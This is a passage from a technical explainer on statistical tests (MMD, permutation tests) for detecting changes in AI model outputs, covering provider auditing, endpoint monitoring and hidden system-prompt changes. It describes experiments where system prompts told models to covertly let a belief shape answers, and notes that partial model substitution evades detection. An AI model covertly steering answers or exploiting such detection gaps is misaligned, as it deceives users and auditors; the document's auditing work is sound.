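The permutation test requires only that the labels be interchangeable under the null hypothesis, and that holds whatever numbers the software computes from a text. The test would keep its false positive rate even if a count of commas replaced the embedding. In the extreme case where a model gives every text the same embedding, all similarities are 1, every grouping gives a statistic of 0, and p is always 1. The test then has no power and produces no false positives.

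Experiments with handwritten digits show how much the test's power can depend on how the data are represented. Mukherjee and Chang compared the raw pixels of images from MNIST, a standard collection, with 84 features from a neural network. The table gives the share of 100 simulated tests that rejected the null hypothesis at the 0.01 level.

| Digits compared | Pixels, 6 images each | Pixels, 10 images each | Learned features, 6 images each |
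|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | 93% | 100% | 99% |
| 3 and 5 | 22% | 66% | 100% |
| 4 and 9 | 8% | 37% | 99% |

For 4 and 9, changing the representation raises the test's power from 8% to 99% with the same number of images. But Mukherjee and Chang had trained the network to recognise these digits, and it classified 99.1% of them correctly. A general text embedding lacks that advantage when applied to chatbot answers, because it has not been trained to tell apart the answers to two particular prompts.

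The protection against false positives depends on how the experimenter prepares the embedding. UMAP has to process both samples together, as the paper's code does. If it processed each sample separately, it could lay them out differently and make two samples from the same prompt look distinct. The rule against using the labels to choose a kernel also applies to choosing an embedding. Mukherjee and Chang preferred GIST-small to all-MiniLM-L6-v2 because it gave their test a better signal-to-noise ratio. If they compared the models on the same abstracts they used to estimate how many the test needs, those estimates are somewhat too low.

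### Seven to fifteen abstracts

With 500 abstracts from each field, the squared MMD was 0.72 between chemistry and electricity, 0.45 between human necessities and electricity, and 0.37 between human necessities and chemistry. All three differences were significant at the 0.01 level.

For comparison, suppose each field formed one tight cluster, far from the other. Slightly more than half of all pairs would then combine texts from different fields, so the median distance would be the distance between the clusters. The kernel similarity would be exp(−1/2), or 0.61, for texts from different fields and about 1 for texts from the same field, giving a squared MMD of 0.79. Less regular layouts can give higher values, such as the 0.982 in the four-text example, but a value of 0.72 still means that chemistry and electricity barely overlap.

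As a negative control, Mukherjee and Chang split each field's 1,000 abstracts in half and compared the halves. None of the three tests rejected. This is reassuring but weak evidence, since a faulty test with a false positive rate of 10% would also pass all three checks 73% of the time. The mathematical guarantee for permutation tests is much better evidence.

They used simulation to find how many abstracts the test needs. For a sample size of seven, the computer draws seven abstracts at random from each field, runs the complete test with all its shuffles, and records whether p is below 0.01. It repeats this many times with fresh draws. The share of runs with p below 0.01 is the rejection rate, which estimates the test's power at that size. Repeating the process for other sizes gives a power curve. The digit experiments used 500 runs per size, which estimates a rate near 95% to within about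 two percentage points.

Chemistry and electricity reached a 95% rejection rate at 7 abstracts per field. The other pairs needed 8 to 15, and the closest pair, human necessities and chemistry, needed 15.

An experimenter can plan a study of two prompts in the same way, by first collecting a few hundred answers to each. The resulting curve describes those answers, and it becomes unreliable as the sample size approaches the number collected, because repeated draws then contain mostly the same texts. Running the simulation with both samples drawn from one prompt's answers would also show the false positive rate at small sample sizes. Mukherjee and Chang report only single tests on large samples, without a curve of this kind.

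### Six images is close to the minimum

The test seems to need even fewer items for the digits than for the patents. For all five pairs that Mukherjee and Chang simulated, the rejection rate passed 95% at six images per digit. That number follows largely from the arithmetic of the permutation test, though they present it as a sign of the method's efficiency.

With 500 shuffles, p is below 0.01 only if at most four of them score at least as high as the actual grouping. If the two digits are perfectly separated, only the actual grouping and the same grouping with the labels swapped reach the top score. Five images per digit give 252 possible groupings, so each shuffle has a 2 in 252 chance of producing one of those two. This happens about four times in 500 shuffles on average, which is right at the limit, so the test rejects in only about 64% of runs. No kernel or embedding can do better as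 long as ties are counted exactly.

| Images per digit | Average hits in 500 shuffles | Rejections if separation is perfect | Reported, Gaussian kernel | Reported, linear kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.3 | 0.1% | – | – |
| 5 | 4.0 | 64% | 68% | 86% |
| 6 | 1.1 | over 99% | 98% | 100% |
| 7 | 0.3 | over 99.9% | 100% | 100% |

The reported rates are for the digits 0 and 7, with 100 simulated tests at each size. The Gaussian kernel's rates of 68% and 98% are about what perfect separation would give, so the difference between five images and six comes almost entirely from the number of possible groupings, not from the digits.

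The linear kernel compares only the average embeddings, and its 86% rejection rate at five images is too far above 64% to be due to chance. The reason may be rounding, because swapping the group labels changes the order in which a computer adds up the similarities, which can change the last decimal place of the result. A shuffle that should tie with the actual grouping may then fall just short and go uncounted. If half of the ties went uncounted this way, the rejection rate would be about 95%. The paper doesn't confirm this explanation, but treating statistics as equal when they differ by less than, say, one part in a billion would prevent the problem.

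The same ceiling weakens the paper's robustness checks. When two groups are completely separate, almost any sensible bandwidth ranks the actual grouping first, so the rejection rate depends mainly on the number of possible groupings. Halving or doubling the bandwidth gave rejection rates of 68% to 75% at five images and 98% to 100% at six, a "plateau of significance" that Mukherjee and Chang take as proof that the result doesn't depend on tuning. A useful check would use overlapping groups, such as answers to similar prompts, where the bandwidth could affect the result.

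Mukherjee and Chang's 2025 paper had already reported that the test needed five or six images for the digits and seven to ten for paintings. Its formula for p left out the "+1". With 500 shuffles and a threshold of p < 0.01, the test rejects under either formula when at most four shuffles give a statistic at least as large as the actual grouping does, so the omission would not have affected these numbers.

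### Patent fields differ far more than most prompts do

The figure of 7 to 15 texts is a poor guide to how many are needed to compare prompts, except where a prompt changes what the answers are about. General embeddings are best at separating subjects, and an abstract about a polymer shares little with one about an amplifier beyond the conventions of patent writing. But two prompts that ask for the same thing in different words, or that differ by one remark about a clone, produce answers on the same subject with much the same vocabulary.

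The smallest squared MMD that a test can detect is inversely proportional to the number of texts per group. If 15 texts per group are enough to detect a squared MMD of 0.37, then detecting 0.1 would take about 55 and detecting 0.03 about 185. These figures assume the same level, the same power and a similar spread of similarities, so they are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

Patent examiners and courts need to distinguish inventions within one narrow field. They rarely need a statistical test to tell chemistry patents from electricity patents. The paper has no within-field experiment on text, but its comparison of similar painting styles comes closer. The squared MMD between human-made Impressionist and Realist paintings was only 0.027, compared with 0.859 between Art Nouveau and Ukiyo-e, the Japanese woodblock tradition.

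### Paired samples and p-values near 1

Mukherjee and Chang also tested whether image noise or watermarks would trigger false rejections. They compared 200 images of a digit with altered copies of the same images, and did this for three digits at eight strengths of noise and eight of watermark. Of the 48 p-values, 45 were 1.00 and the lowest was 0.85, which they call "extreme robustness".

The pairing produces most of this result. Two independent samples from one source give p-values scattered fairly evenly between 0 and 1, so about half should fall below 0.5. Here each image had a near-duplicate in the other sample, much like the matching samples that gave an estimate of −0.237 and p = 1 in the worked example. If the copies have exactly the same embeddings as the originals, the unbiased estimate of squared MMD is

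(2/n)(s − 1)

where s is the average similarity between different images of the digit. With n = 200 and s around 0.6, this gives −0.004. The paper's estimates lie between −0.003 and −0.005 in all 48 cases. Mukherjee and Chang put the minus signs down to the variance of the estimator, but random variation would have made some of the values positive.

The embedding may well still be robust, since they added noise to the images when training the network. But the test is only weak evidence of that, because a real shift has to outweigh the effect of the pairing before p starts to fall. With paintings, strong noise brought p below 0.01 in all three styles they tried, so the pairing doesn't hide every shift. A fairer test would compare altered copies of some images with clean versions of *other* images.

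The same problem arises in prompt experiments when each question gets one answer under each prompt. Two answers to a question about volcanoes have similar embeddings, whichever prompt produced them. Shuffling all the answers together can hide a real effect of the prompt, which is another reason to shuffle only within each question. With q questions there are then 2^q groupings, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/2^q, and rejecting at the 0.01 level takes at least eight questions.

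### Different from human work and still copied

Mukherjee and Chang draw a large conclusion from their experiments with paintings: generative AI models mainly produce something new, by interpolating between what they have learned. Critics say that the models merely regurgitate their training data. Mukherjee and Chang argue that if this were so, the output would have the same distribution as human work, but the test found a difference between human and AI images in all ten styles.

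The inference fails at its first step because a model can copy its training data without copying it in proportion. A model that reproduced only the hundred most famous paintings in its training data would have a very different distribution from human art as a whole, so the test would reject even though every image was a copy. Blurred or oddly coloured copies would also differ from the originals. The researchers couldn't see the training data, so they used a curated collection of 60,000 paintings in its place. Even perfect copies would differ from that collection if the training data did.

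The authors accept part of this. They write the output distribution as a mixture in which a share ε consists of training examples and the rest is new, and they warn that the test will miss the copies if ε is small. But the test can also miss a much larger share of copies. If D is the difference in mean features between the new work and the training data, the difference for the whole mixture is (1 − ε)D, so the squared MMD is (1 − ε)² times what it would be without any copying. It falls to 49% of that value if 30% of the texts are copies, and to 25% if half are. For example, the squared MMD between chemistry and electricity abstracts is 0.72. If 30% of one side's texts were copied from the other, it would still be 0.35, and about 15 or 16 texts per side would be enough to detect a difference.

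They add that people could tell the AI images from human ones only about 58% of the time, and they interpret this, together with the test result, as a sign of "interpolative" creativity. But much of the contrast between the two results comes from the number of images, because people judged single images while the test compares whole sets. If someone is right 58% of the time on each image, independently, a majority vote of their judgments on 100 images from one source would identify the source about 94% of the time.

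Mukherjee and Chang also looked for copies. They compared 2,500 images from each of two generators with 2,500 human paintings, and flagged an image if it was closer to its nearest painting than 99% of human works were to theirs. They flagged seven images on at least one of three measures, and inspection showed that none was a copy. This is better evidence about copying than any MMD, but it covers only those 2,500 paintings, so it would have missed a copy of any other work.

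For text, it is sometimes possible to search the training data directly. OlmoTrace, a tool from the research institute Ai2, links the output of Ai2's open Olmo language models to matching passages in their training data. The search requires access to that data, which most companies don't give, and exact matching misses close paraphrases.

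## Model Equality Testing: comparing outputs over many prompts

An instruction such as "answer briefly" applies to whatever a user asks next, so testing it on a single question is not enough. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) extended the kernel test to many prompts at once, though for a different purpose. Many companies sell access to the same open model, and customers see only the text it generates. A company can cut costs by quantizing the model, which means storing its weights (the learned numbers) less precisely. Gao and colleagues compared text from these companies with text they generated themselves using Meta's published weights.

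### One test over many questions

In Model Equality Testing, the tester picks a prompt x at random from a fixed list, collects one completion y, and records the pair (x, y). The tester repeats this N times for each side of the comparison. Both sides use the same list with the same probabilities, so the two distributions of pairs can differ only if the distribution of completions differs for at least one prompt.

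The kernel for two pairs is the similarity of their completions if the prompts are identical, and zero otherwise. The test therefore never compares a continuation of a French sentence with a continuation of a Russian one. With m equally likely prompts, the squared MMD is

MMD² = (MMD₁² + MMD₂² + … + MMDₘ²) / m²

where MMD₁² is the squared MMD for the first prompt alone, and so on. Gao and colleagues give the average over prompts instead, which is m times larger, but a constant factor doesn't change the test.

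The same test can compare two instructions, with x as the user's question and the two instructions in place of the provider and the reference. The null hypothesis is that both instructions give the same output distribution for every question on the list, so a rejection is evidence that the distributions differ for at least one question. The instruction must not be part of x. Otherwise no pair from one instruction would share its x with a pair from the other, every similarity between the two samples would be zero, and the test would reject even if the answers were identical.

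The tester draws the prompts at random, so the prompt-answer pairs are independent and the permutation test can shuffle them freely. It needs to shuffle answers within each prompt only if the design fixes how many answers each prompt gets.

### Three string kernels

Gao and colleagues did without an embedding and compared the completions as strings of tokens, using three kernels:

- The one-hot kernel is 1 if two texts are identical and 0 if they aren't.
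- The all-substrings kernel takes every run of consecutive tokens, multiplies the number of times it occurs in one text by the number of times it occurs in the other, and adds up the products.
- The Hamming kernel lines the texts up from the start and counts the positions where they have the same token. Texts shorter than the maximum length L get padding at the end, and matching padding counts too.

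Take three short texts with L = 8, and treat each word as one token:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | the | cat | sat | on | the | mat | (pad) | (pad) |
| Text 2 | the | cat | lay | on | the | mat | (pad) | (pad) |
| Text 3 | the | black | cat | sat | on | the | mat | (pad) |

| Similarity to text 1 | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
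| Hamming | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| All-substrings | 23 | 11 | 18 |
| One-hot | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Text 2 replaces one word and loses one Hamming match. Text 3 adds one word, which shifts every later word one place to the right, so only the opening "the" and the last padding token still match. The all-substrings kernel instead gives Text 3 a higher similarity than Text 2, because the insertion leaves long runs such as "cat sat on the mat" intact.

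Gao and colleagues also tried a kernel based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Its power against three changes to the model Llama-3 8B was only 0.14 to 0.16, compared with 0.79 to 1.00 for the Hamming kernel. Edit distance itself seems to solve the alignment problem, since texts 2 and 3 are both one edit away from text 1. The low power probably comes from the kernel's formula, exp(−distance), which has no bandwidth, so two texts that are 20 edits apart have a similarity of 0.000000002. For texts of 50 tokens, this kernel is hardly different from the one-hot kernel.

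The one-hot kernel is characteristic, but it can only work if answers repeat. Ten long answers per prompt may contain no duplicates, which makes the estimate exactly zero. The kernel suits tasks with few possible answers. *AgentProv* (2026) uses it to compare which tools an AI agent chooses, where the statistic reduces to the squared distance between two tables of frequencies.

### What the Hamming kernel misses

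The Hamming kernel has one feature for each pair of position and token. Averaging these features over a distribution gives the probability of each token at each position, so the squared MMD is the sum of the squared differences between the two distributions' probabilities. The squared MMD therefore does not depend on which tokens occur together.

Suppose a model answers "great idea" or "bad plan" with equal probability under one prompt, and "great plan" or "bad idea" with equal probability under another. Under both prompts, the first word is "great" half the time and the second word is "idea" half the time. The Hamming MMD is therefore zero, although the two prompts never produce the same answer. The one-hot kernel gives a squared MMD of 1.

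Something like this may have happened when Gao and colleagues compared a model stored with 32 bits per weight with the same model at 16 bits. The power of the Hamming test rose only slowly with the sample size, while other tests eventually reached 100% power.

The kernel is also very sensitive to differences an experimenter may not care about. If an instruction makes the model open every answer with "Certainly!", the difference at the first position can be enough for the test to reject, even if the rest of the answer is unchanged. Padding makes the kernel sensitive to length too, unless the length limit cuts off nearly every answer.

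### How often the test finds a change

For the main simulations, Gao and colleagues drew 25 snippets of 100 characters from Wikipedia in five languages and asked models to continue them for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. They compared each original model with versions at 16-, 8- and 4-bit precision, and with a watermarked version, which slightly favours certain tokens so that its text can be recognised. They tested at a significance level of 0.05 and repeated the simulations with ten different sets of 25 snippets.

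With an average of ten completions per prompt, the median power of the Hamming test was 77.4%. The median conceals a wide spread:

| Model | Watermark | 4 bits | 8 bits | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

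The last column is a negative control that compares each model with itself, and its rates are close to the 0.05 significance level. These controls are more convincing than the three single tests on patent abstracts because each rate is based on a thousand tests.

The test easily detected larger changes. When the temperature was halved, its power was 100% for all three models tested. It also detected a change in Llama-3 8B's Wikipedia continuations more than half the time after the model was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of code for a single pass of 42 steps.

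Lengthening the completions from 1 to 50 tokens weakened the one-hot test and two classical tests based on counts, because longer texts rarely repeat. The Hamming test retained the most power, but it became weaker when Gao and colleagues compared characters instead of tokens, as testers must when models split text into tokens differently. For Llama-3 8B, its power fell from 1.00 to 0.62 against the watermarked version and from 0.79 to 0.30 against the 8-bit version. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of possible texts. Misalignment may also contribute, since replacing a word with a longer one removes only one token match but shifts every later character. Using fifty completions per prompt raised the power to 1.00 and 0.96. Even with characters and only ten completions per prompt, the test always distinguished models from different families, though its power fell as low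 as 0.53 between two Llama models.

Power also depended on the prompts, and their language mattered far more than the type of task. Creative tasks were no harder than constrained ones such as writing code. But against the 8-bit version of Llama-3 8B, power was 11% with English snippets only, 24% with Russian, and 100% with French or Spanish. A tester who used only English would probably have concluded that 8-bit storage doesn't change the model's outputs.

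### More questions or more answers

Gao and colleagues found that the test's power rises with the number of prompts, which they varied from 1 to 100. They used ten completions per prompt, so the runs with more prompts also had more data. The result therefore doesn't show how many prompts to use when the total number of completions is fixed.

The test only compares answers to the same question, so spreading a fixed number of answers over more questions leaves fewer comparisons. The table shows how much the average squared MMD per question varies by chance when the instructions make no difference, assuming answers are about as varied for one question as for another.

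| Questions × answers per instruction | Total answers per instruction | Same-question pairs per instruction | Chance variation, relative to first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 × 10 | 250 | 1,125 | 1.00 |
| 5 × 50 | 250 | 6,125 | 0.43 |
| 1 × 250 | 250 | 31,125 | 0.19 |
| 100 × 10 | 1,000 | 4,500 | 0.50 |
| 25 × 40 | 1,000 | 19,500 | 0.24 |

An instruction affects some questions more than others, as the language results show, and a single question may be one it barely affects. Taking all the samples from one question would be best if the instruction affected every question equally. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found that sampling five prompts ten times each detected model changes better than sampling one prompt fifty times. Their test uses only the first token of each answer, so the best way to divide samples among prompts may differ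 for long answers.

### Thirty-one endpoints in the summer of 2024

Between July 4 and August 27, 2024, Gao and colleagues collected text from 31 endpoints run by nine companies, each serving one of four Llama models. The test flagged 11 endpoints: all four from Perplexity, all four from Amazon Bedrock, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. These results apply only to that summer, because the services have since changed and Anyscale closed its endpoints during the study.

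Providers commonly use 16 bits, so to avoid flagging them for this, the audit rejected equality only if the text differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit model's. It used a significance level of 0.01, divided by three for models tested on three sets of prompts, and flagged an endpoint if at least half of the repeated tests rejected equality. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

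The test can flag a model's outputs as different without identifying the cause. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its sample texts repeatedly mentioned the same publisher and year, which Gao and colleagues took as a sign of less varied output. A lower temperature could produce that with the original weights, so the distance doesn't necessarily mean that Perplexity used a different model.

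A version can be flagged even if its answers are no worse. On 20 programming problems, Fireworks' Llama-3.1 8B gave correct answers 68% of the time and the 32-bit reference 67%, yet the test flagged Fireworks' version every time. Groq's version, which was also flagged, scored 26%. The audit treated the 16-bit and 32-bit references as equally acceptable, but the 16-bit reference scored only 39%, 28 points below the 32-bit one, while Fireworks' version was within 1 point of it.

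### Why a later study found so little power

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran the Hamming test on much the same task in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, with 25 Wikipedia snippets, 50 tokens and temperature 1. For smaller models, the test's power stayed below 0.2 and was usually near 0.05, no better than chance. They concluded that such tests "cannot be fully trusted".

Much of the gap arises because the studies tested different changes. The 77.4% is a median over several changes, including watermarks and 4-bit storage, whereas Cai and colleagues tested only 8-bit storage. Gao and colleagues also found low power for 8-bit storage with most small models, such as 0.08 for Llama-3.1 8B and 0.06 for Gemma-2 9B. The exception was Llama-3 8B, at 0.79. Sample size could explain more of the gap, but Cai and colleagues don't give the number of completions per prompt in their description of the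 experiment. They computed p-values by shuffling, while Gao and colleagues mostly simulated fresh samples from the reference model. This difference is unlikely to matter, since Gao and colleagues got similar power with both methods.

Cai and colleagues also considered a provider that answers only some requests with the cheaper model. For the 70B models, where full substitution was easier to detect, the test's power fell to about 0.05 when the cheaper model answered 20% of requests. The squared MMD is proportional to the square of the share of substituted answers, so at 20% it is a twenty-fifth of its value under full substitution, and the test needs roughly 25 times as many answers. An instruction that changes only one answer in five is just as hard to detect.

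Their other objection is that the distance between two faithful copies of a model can be large, and they give Together AI as an example. In the 2024 audit, however, Together's endpoints passed every test. They came closest to failing with Llama-3.1 8B on the programming problems, where the test rejected 27% of the time. That is far above the test's 1% level, but the test also rejected the 32-bit reference 10% of the time on the same problems, when it should almost never have done so.

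Honest copies of the same model can produce different outputs. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) ran one Qwen model with two common software packages and found differences about as large as those caused by compressing part of the model's working memory to 8 bits. They argue that users must decide which differences to accept. If the null hypothesis is that two output distributions are identical, rejecting it here is correct, even though nobody cheated.

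A tester can instead widen the null hypothesis to cover every acceptable configuration, but this greatly reduces the test's power. *API-TAIL* (2026) set its thresholds high enough for the worst of 16 to 19 configurations, which included different temperatures, repetition penalties, and a default system prompt. With 200 requests, an adapted Hamming test then never detected a provider that replaced 10% of its answers. The study treats a system prompt as harmless variation, but in a comparison of instructions, the system prompt may be what is being tested. Someone comparing two instructions can keep the narrow null hypothesis, because both go to the same endpoint and there are no differences between providers to allow for.

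### Watching an endpoint over time

Newer methods repeat the comparison every few hours. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Stability Monitor. It sends an endpoint 800 requests from a fixed set of prompts and embeds the replies, each only a few tokens long. For each prompt, it computes the energy distance between the new replies and a stored baseline. It then sums these distances and gets a p-value by shuffling replies between the two sets within each prompt.

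Testing every hour at the 0.05 level would produce more than one false alarm a day on average. Stability Monitor therefore accumulates evidence with e-values, which are scores that average at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. One way to turn a p-value into an e-value is 1/(2√p), which gives 5 for p = 0.01 and 0.5 for p = 1. If each comparison uses fresh data, the tester can multiply the e-values, and the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 under the null hypothesis. Two p-values of 0.01 in a row give a product of 25, which is enough to raise an alarm.

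This would also suit an experiment on prompts. The experimenter could collect answers in batches and stop as soon as the product passes 20, without inflating the false positive rate. Each batch needs new answers to both instructions. Stability Monitor instead compares every new set with the same baseline, so an unusual baseline would lower all the later p-values together, and simple multiplication would no longer be safe. Stability Monitor doesn't specify how it combines the p-values. It also leaves out the "+1" when computing p, so p can be zero, which the formula above would turn into infinite evidence.

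In controlled trials, Stability Monitor detected a new model family, a new version, different software and 8-bit storage at the next check. It took 18 checks, or 14,400 requests, to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025 it flagged a model served by the company Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved the model to other hardware after a machine failed.

Chauvin and colleagues reduce the cost by choosing prompts that are sensitive to small changes in the model. For some prompts, two tokens nearly tie as the most likely first token of the answer, so the first token varies even at temperature 0, and a tiny change in the model can break the tie. To find these prompts, they send very short random prompts three times each and keep those that get more than one answer. Each check then samples five of the kept prompts three times each. On small open models with known changes,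 this method scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, at a projected $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The Hamming test scored 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

They monitored 53 live endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One change matched a public notice from Together AI that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another. Near-tied prompts are useful for detecting such changes because they are so sensitive, but this also makes them a poor choice for judging an instruction. Almost any added text might change the output on these prompts, so a difference there would not show that the instruction affects ordinary questions.

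### Finding the questions behind a difference

A rejection over 25 questions doesn't show which questions the instruction affected. Because the statistic is a sum over questions, the simplest way to find out is to run a separate permutation test on each question's term. With 25 tests, the usual correction for multiple testing lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.002. A p-value that low requires at least seven answers to each question under each instruction, and at least 499 shuffles per test.

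That requires a lot of answers when there are thousands of questions. *PromptSplit* (Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia, 2026) replaces the rule that prompts must be identical with a second kernel, which scores how similar two prompts are. The similarity of two prompt–answer pairs is the similarity of their prompts multiplied by the similarity of their answers. This lets the method compare answers to different but related questions, so one answer per question can be enough.

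For each side, PromptSplit then averages the products of every two features over these pairs, and it subtracts the second side's table of averages from the first's. The eigenvectors of the difference are directions in which the two sides differ, and a large positive eigenvalue marks a kind of pair that is much more common on the first side. The user reads the pairs that score highest in that direction to see what they have in common. If both sides have equal weight, the squared eigenvalues add up to a squared MMD computed with the square of the original kernel, so PromptSplit in effect splits that squared MMD into one part for each direction.

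Lotfian and colleagues applied it to Qwen 3's and Gemma 3's answers to 20,000 trivia questions. One leading direction picked out questions about actors. Qwen 3 kept answering these with "Morgan Freeman", while Gemma 3 gave various names. Another direction picked out questions about US presidents.

A smaller experiment comes closer to comparing instructions, since both sets of answers came from DeepSeek-R1 under different constraints. The constraints changed its answers about film genres (from action to horror) and historical events (from the fall of the Roman Empire to the Peloponnesian War), but were meant to leave its answers to a third group of prompts, on persuading people to buy green products, unchanged. PromptSplit found two large positive eigenvalues, one for each altered group.

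PromptSplit ranks differences but doesn't test them, and even two samples from the same instruction would give some positive eigenvalues. To test whether the largest eigenvalue exceeds what chance produces, the experimenter can repeatedly shuffle the labels and recompute it. Testing a particular group of questions that PromptSplit picked out requires new answers to those questions, because the original answers were used to select the group.

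## System prompts: detecting a changed instruction behind a chatbot

A company can change how its chatbot answers by rewriting the system prompt, without changing the model. Users don't see this prompt, and developers rarely disclose it, according to *AISPA* (2026), which calls for outside auditors to check system prompts in confidence. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change but never published the altered prompt, as Kröger and Barkett note in *Don't Change My View* (2025). Without access to the prompt, outsiders can only compare the chatbot's answers from before and after the change.

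### Prompt Detective

Levin and colleagues designed a test for this kind of comparison in *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (2025). They had a different problem in mind, that of a developer who suspects that a rival's chatbot runs on a copy of the developer's own system prompt. The test, Prompt Detective, compares the rival's answers with those of a reference model that uses the known prompt. Kröger and Barkett set out the steps:

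1. Send the same n questions to both systems, k times each.
2. Turn every answer into an embedding.
3. Average all the embeddings from each system, and compute the cosine similarity of the two averages.
4. For each question, pool the 2k answers and split them at random into two groups of k. Then recompute the two averages and their similarity.
5. Repeat step 4 many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a similarity no higher than the actual one.

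This is the permutation test from the worked example with a different statistic, and a low value of that statistic is now evidence against the null hypothesis. It omits the "+1", which makes little difference with thousands of shuffles.

The test has limited use for detecting a copied prompt. To show copying, the developer needs evidence that the two prompts are the same, but a high p-value may only mean that there were too few answers to detect a difference. A low p-value doesn't rule out copying either. Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt can cause a detectable shift, so a rival who copied the prompt and changed a few words might get detectably different answers.

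### An audit for ideological bias

Kröger and Barkett apply the same test in a way that relies only on rejections of the null hypothesis. An auditor asks a chatbot a fixed set of questions on a sensitive topic, stores the answers, and asks the same questions again later. A low p-value for the difference between the two sets of answers suggests that something has changed.

They simulated the change by collecting the second set of answers under a different system prompt. GPT-4o wrote five open questions for each experiment, such as whether religious traditions should influence national laws. In the religious experiment, the first prompt was a neutral line such as "You are a helpful assistant." The second added a sentence that assigned the model one of twenty outlooks, from Catholic to Satanist to agnostic, in one of twenty phrasings. The conspiracy experiment worked the same way with twenty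 political controversies, including Pizzagate and the flat Earth. Its prompts instructed the model to let the belief influence its answers without stating it. The questions were about general politics, such as economic inequality and schools.

The third experiment used the system prompt that xAI publishes for Grok 4, which has more than twenty instructions, many of them about subscriptions and search. Kröger and Barkett added an instruction to favour answers in line with traditional values and Judeo-Christian ethics, and rewrote four others in the same spirit. Each experiment included negative controls, which compared a prompt with itself. The significance level was 0.05.

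| Change to the system prompt | Model | Changes detected | False alarms in controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious outlook | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Conspiracy belief | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Grok 4, conservative Christian | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

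The controls gave 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons, or 2.6%, which is consistent with the chosen rate of 5%. The p-values of the other controls averaged between 0.49 and 0.62 in each row, close to the 0.525 expected if they were spread evenly from 0.05 to 1. So the test behaves as it should when nothing has changed. It is harder to predict the test's power in another audit, because Kröger and Barkett don't give the number of answers per question.

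The test missed 9 of 231 religious changes but only 1 of 186 conspiracy changes, although the conspiracy prompts were meant to be subtler. They may have been subtler only in content, because each adds a sentence or two about tone, community and discretion, which could alter the style of every answer. Some of the religious prompts contain little instruction. One phrasing just describes the model as "optimized for helping users" of a given faith, and a chatbot told it is agnostic may answer much as it did before. Kröger and Barkett don't identify the pairs the test missed, so this explanation is a guess.

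The perfect score for Grok 4 comes from 37 comparisons of one pair of prompts. With 95% confidence, the test's power against that particular rewrite is above about 92%. The result doesn't show how often the test would catch other edits to a long prompt, such as a single changed line. It may also depend on the choice of questions, since one of the five asked directly about prayer in schools and religious symbols in courts.

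### A change of prompt or a change of values

None of these rejections shows that the model's values shifted. In the first two experiments, every altered prompt was longer than its neutral partner, and every control used identical prompts. Adding a sentence that tells the model it is a keen gardener might have caused rejections just as often. Kröger and Barkett unintentionally illustrate the problem with two answers to a question on abortion. The answer under a conservative Christian prompt favours protecting the unborn, but it consists of three paragraphs of prose, while the neutral answer has two bulleted lists. An embedding could separate the two by their layout. The researchers accept that the method may flag trivial changes, and suggest following up a rejection by comparing the model's answers with the positions of political parties. Testing neutral additions of the same length would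 have been a simpler first step.

The audit also can detect only changes. If a company had steered its chatbot since its release, the stored answers would already contain the bias, and later answers would match them.

*AgentProv*, which checks a model's identity by the tools it chooses, shows how small a change can trigger a test. Its experiment kept the weights of five small models fixed and compared answers without a system prompt to answers with one. The system prompt was a single space, the line "You are a helpful assistant.", or about fifty tokens of customer-service instructions.

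| Test | Single space | Short line | Fifty tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD, Hamming kernel on text | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| MMD on text embeddings | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| MMD on tool choices | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

*AgentProv* counts all fourteen rejections as false positives because the model was the same, but for someone looking for a changed instruction, they are correct detections. The tests used different prompts and numbers of samples, so the table isn't a fair ranking of the kernels. The table also suggests a way to tell a new prompt from a new model, which Prompt Detective can't do alone. *AgentProv*'s test of tool choices rejected all 630 pairs of different models, so if the text changes and the tool choices don't, a new system prompt is the more likely cause.

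Providers report how many prompt tokens they billed for, and a count higher than the auditor's own means that the provider added text. *AgentProv* scanned 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, and found that 44% departed from the model's official format. Of nine endpoints it examined further, five had between one and 25 extra tokens. The Hamming test flagged all five, but it also flagged three of the four without extra tokens. Comparing token counts takes almost no effort, but it can't detect a rewrite with the same number of tokens.

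### What a comparison of averages misses

Prompt Detective's statistic is close to an MMD with the simplest possible kernel. A linear kernel takes the embeddings themselves as features, so k(x, y) = x·y. If a and b are the mean embeddings under the two prompts and θ is the angle between them, the squared MMD is

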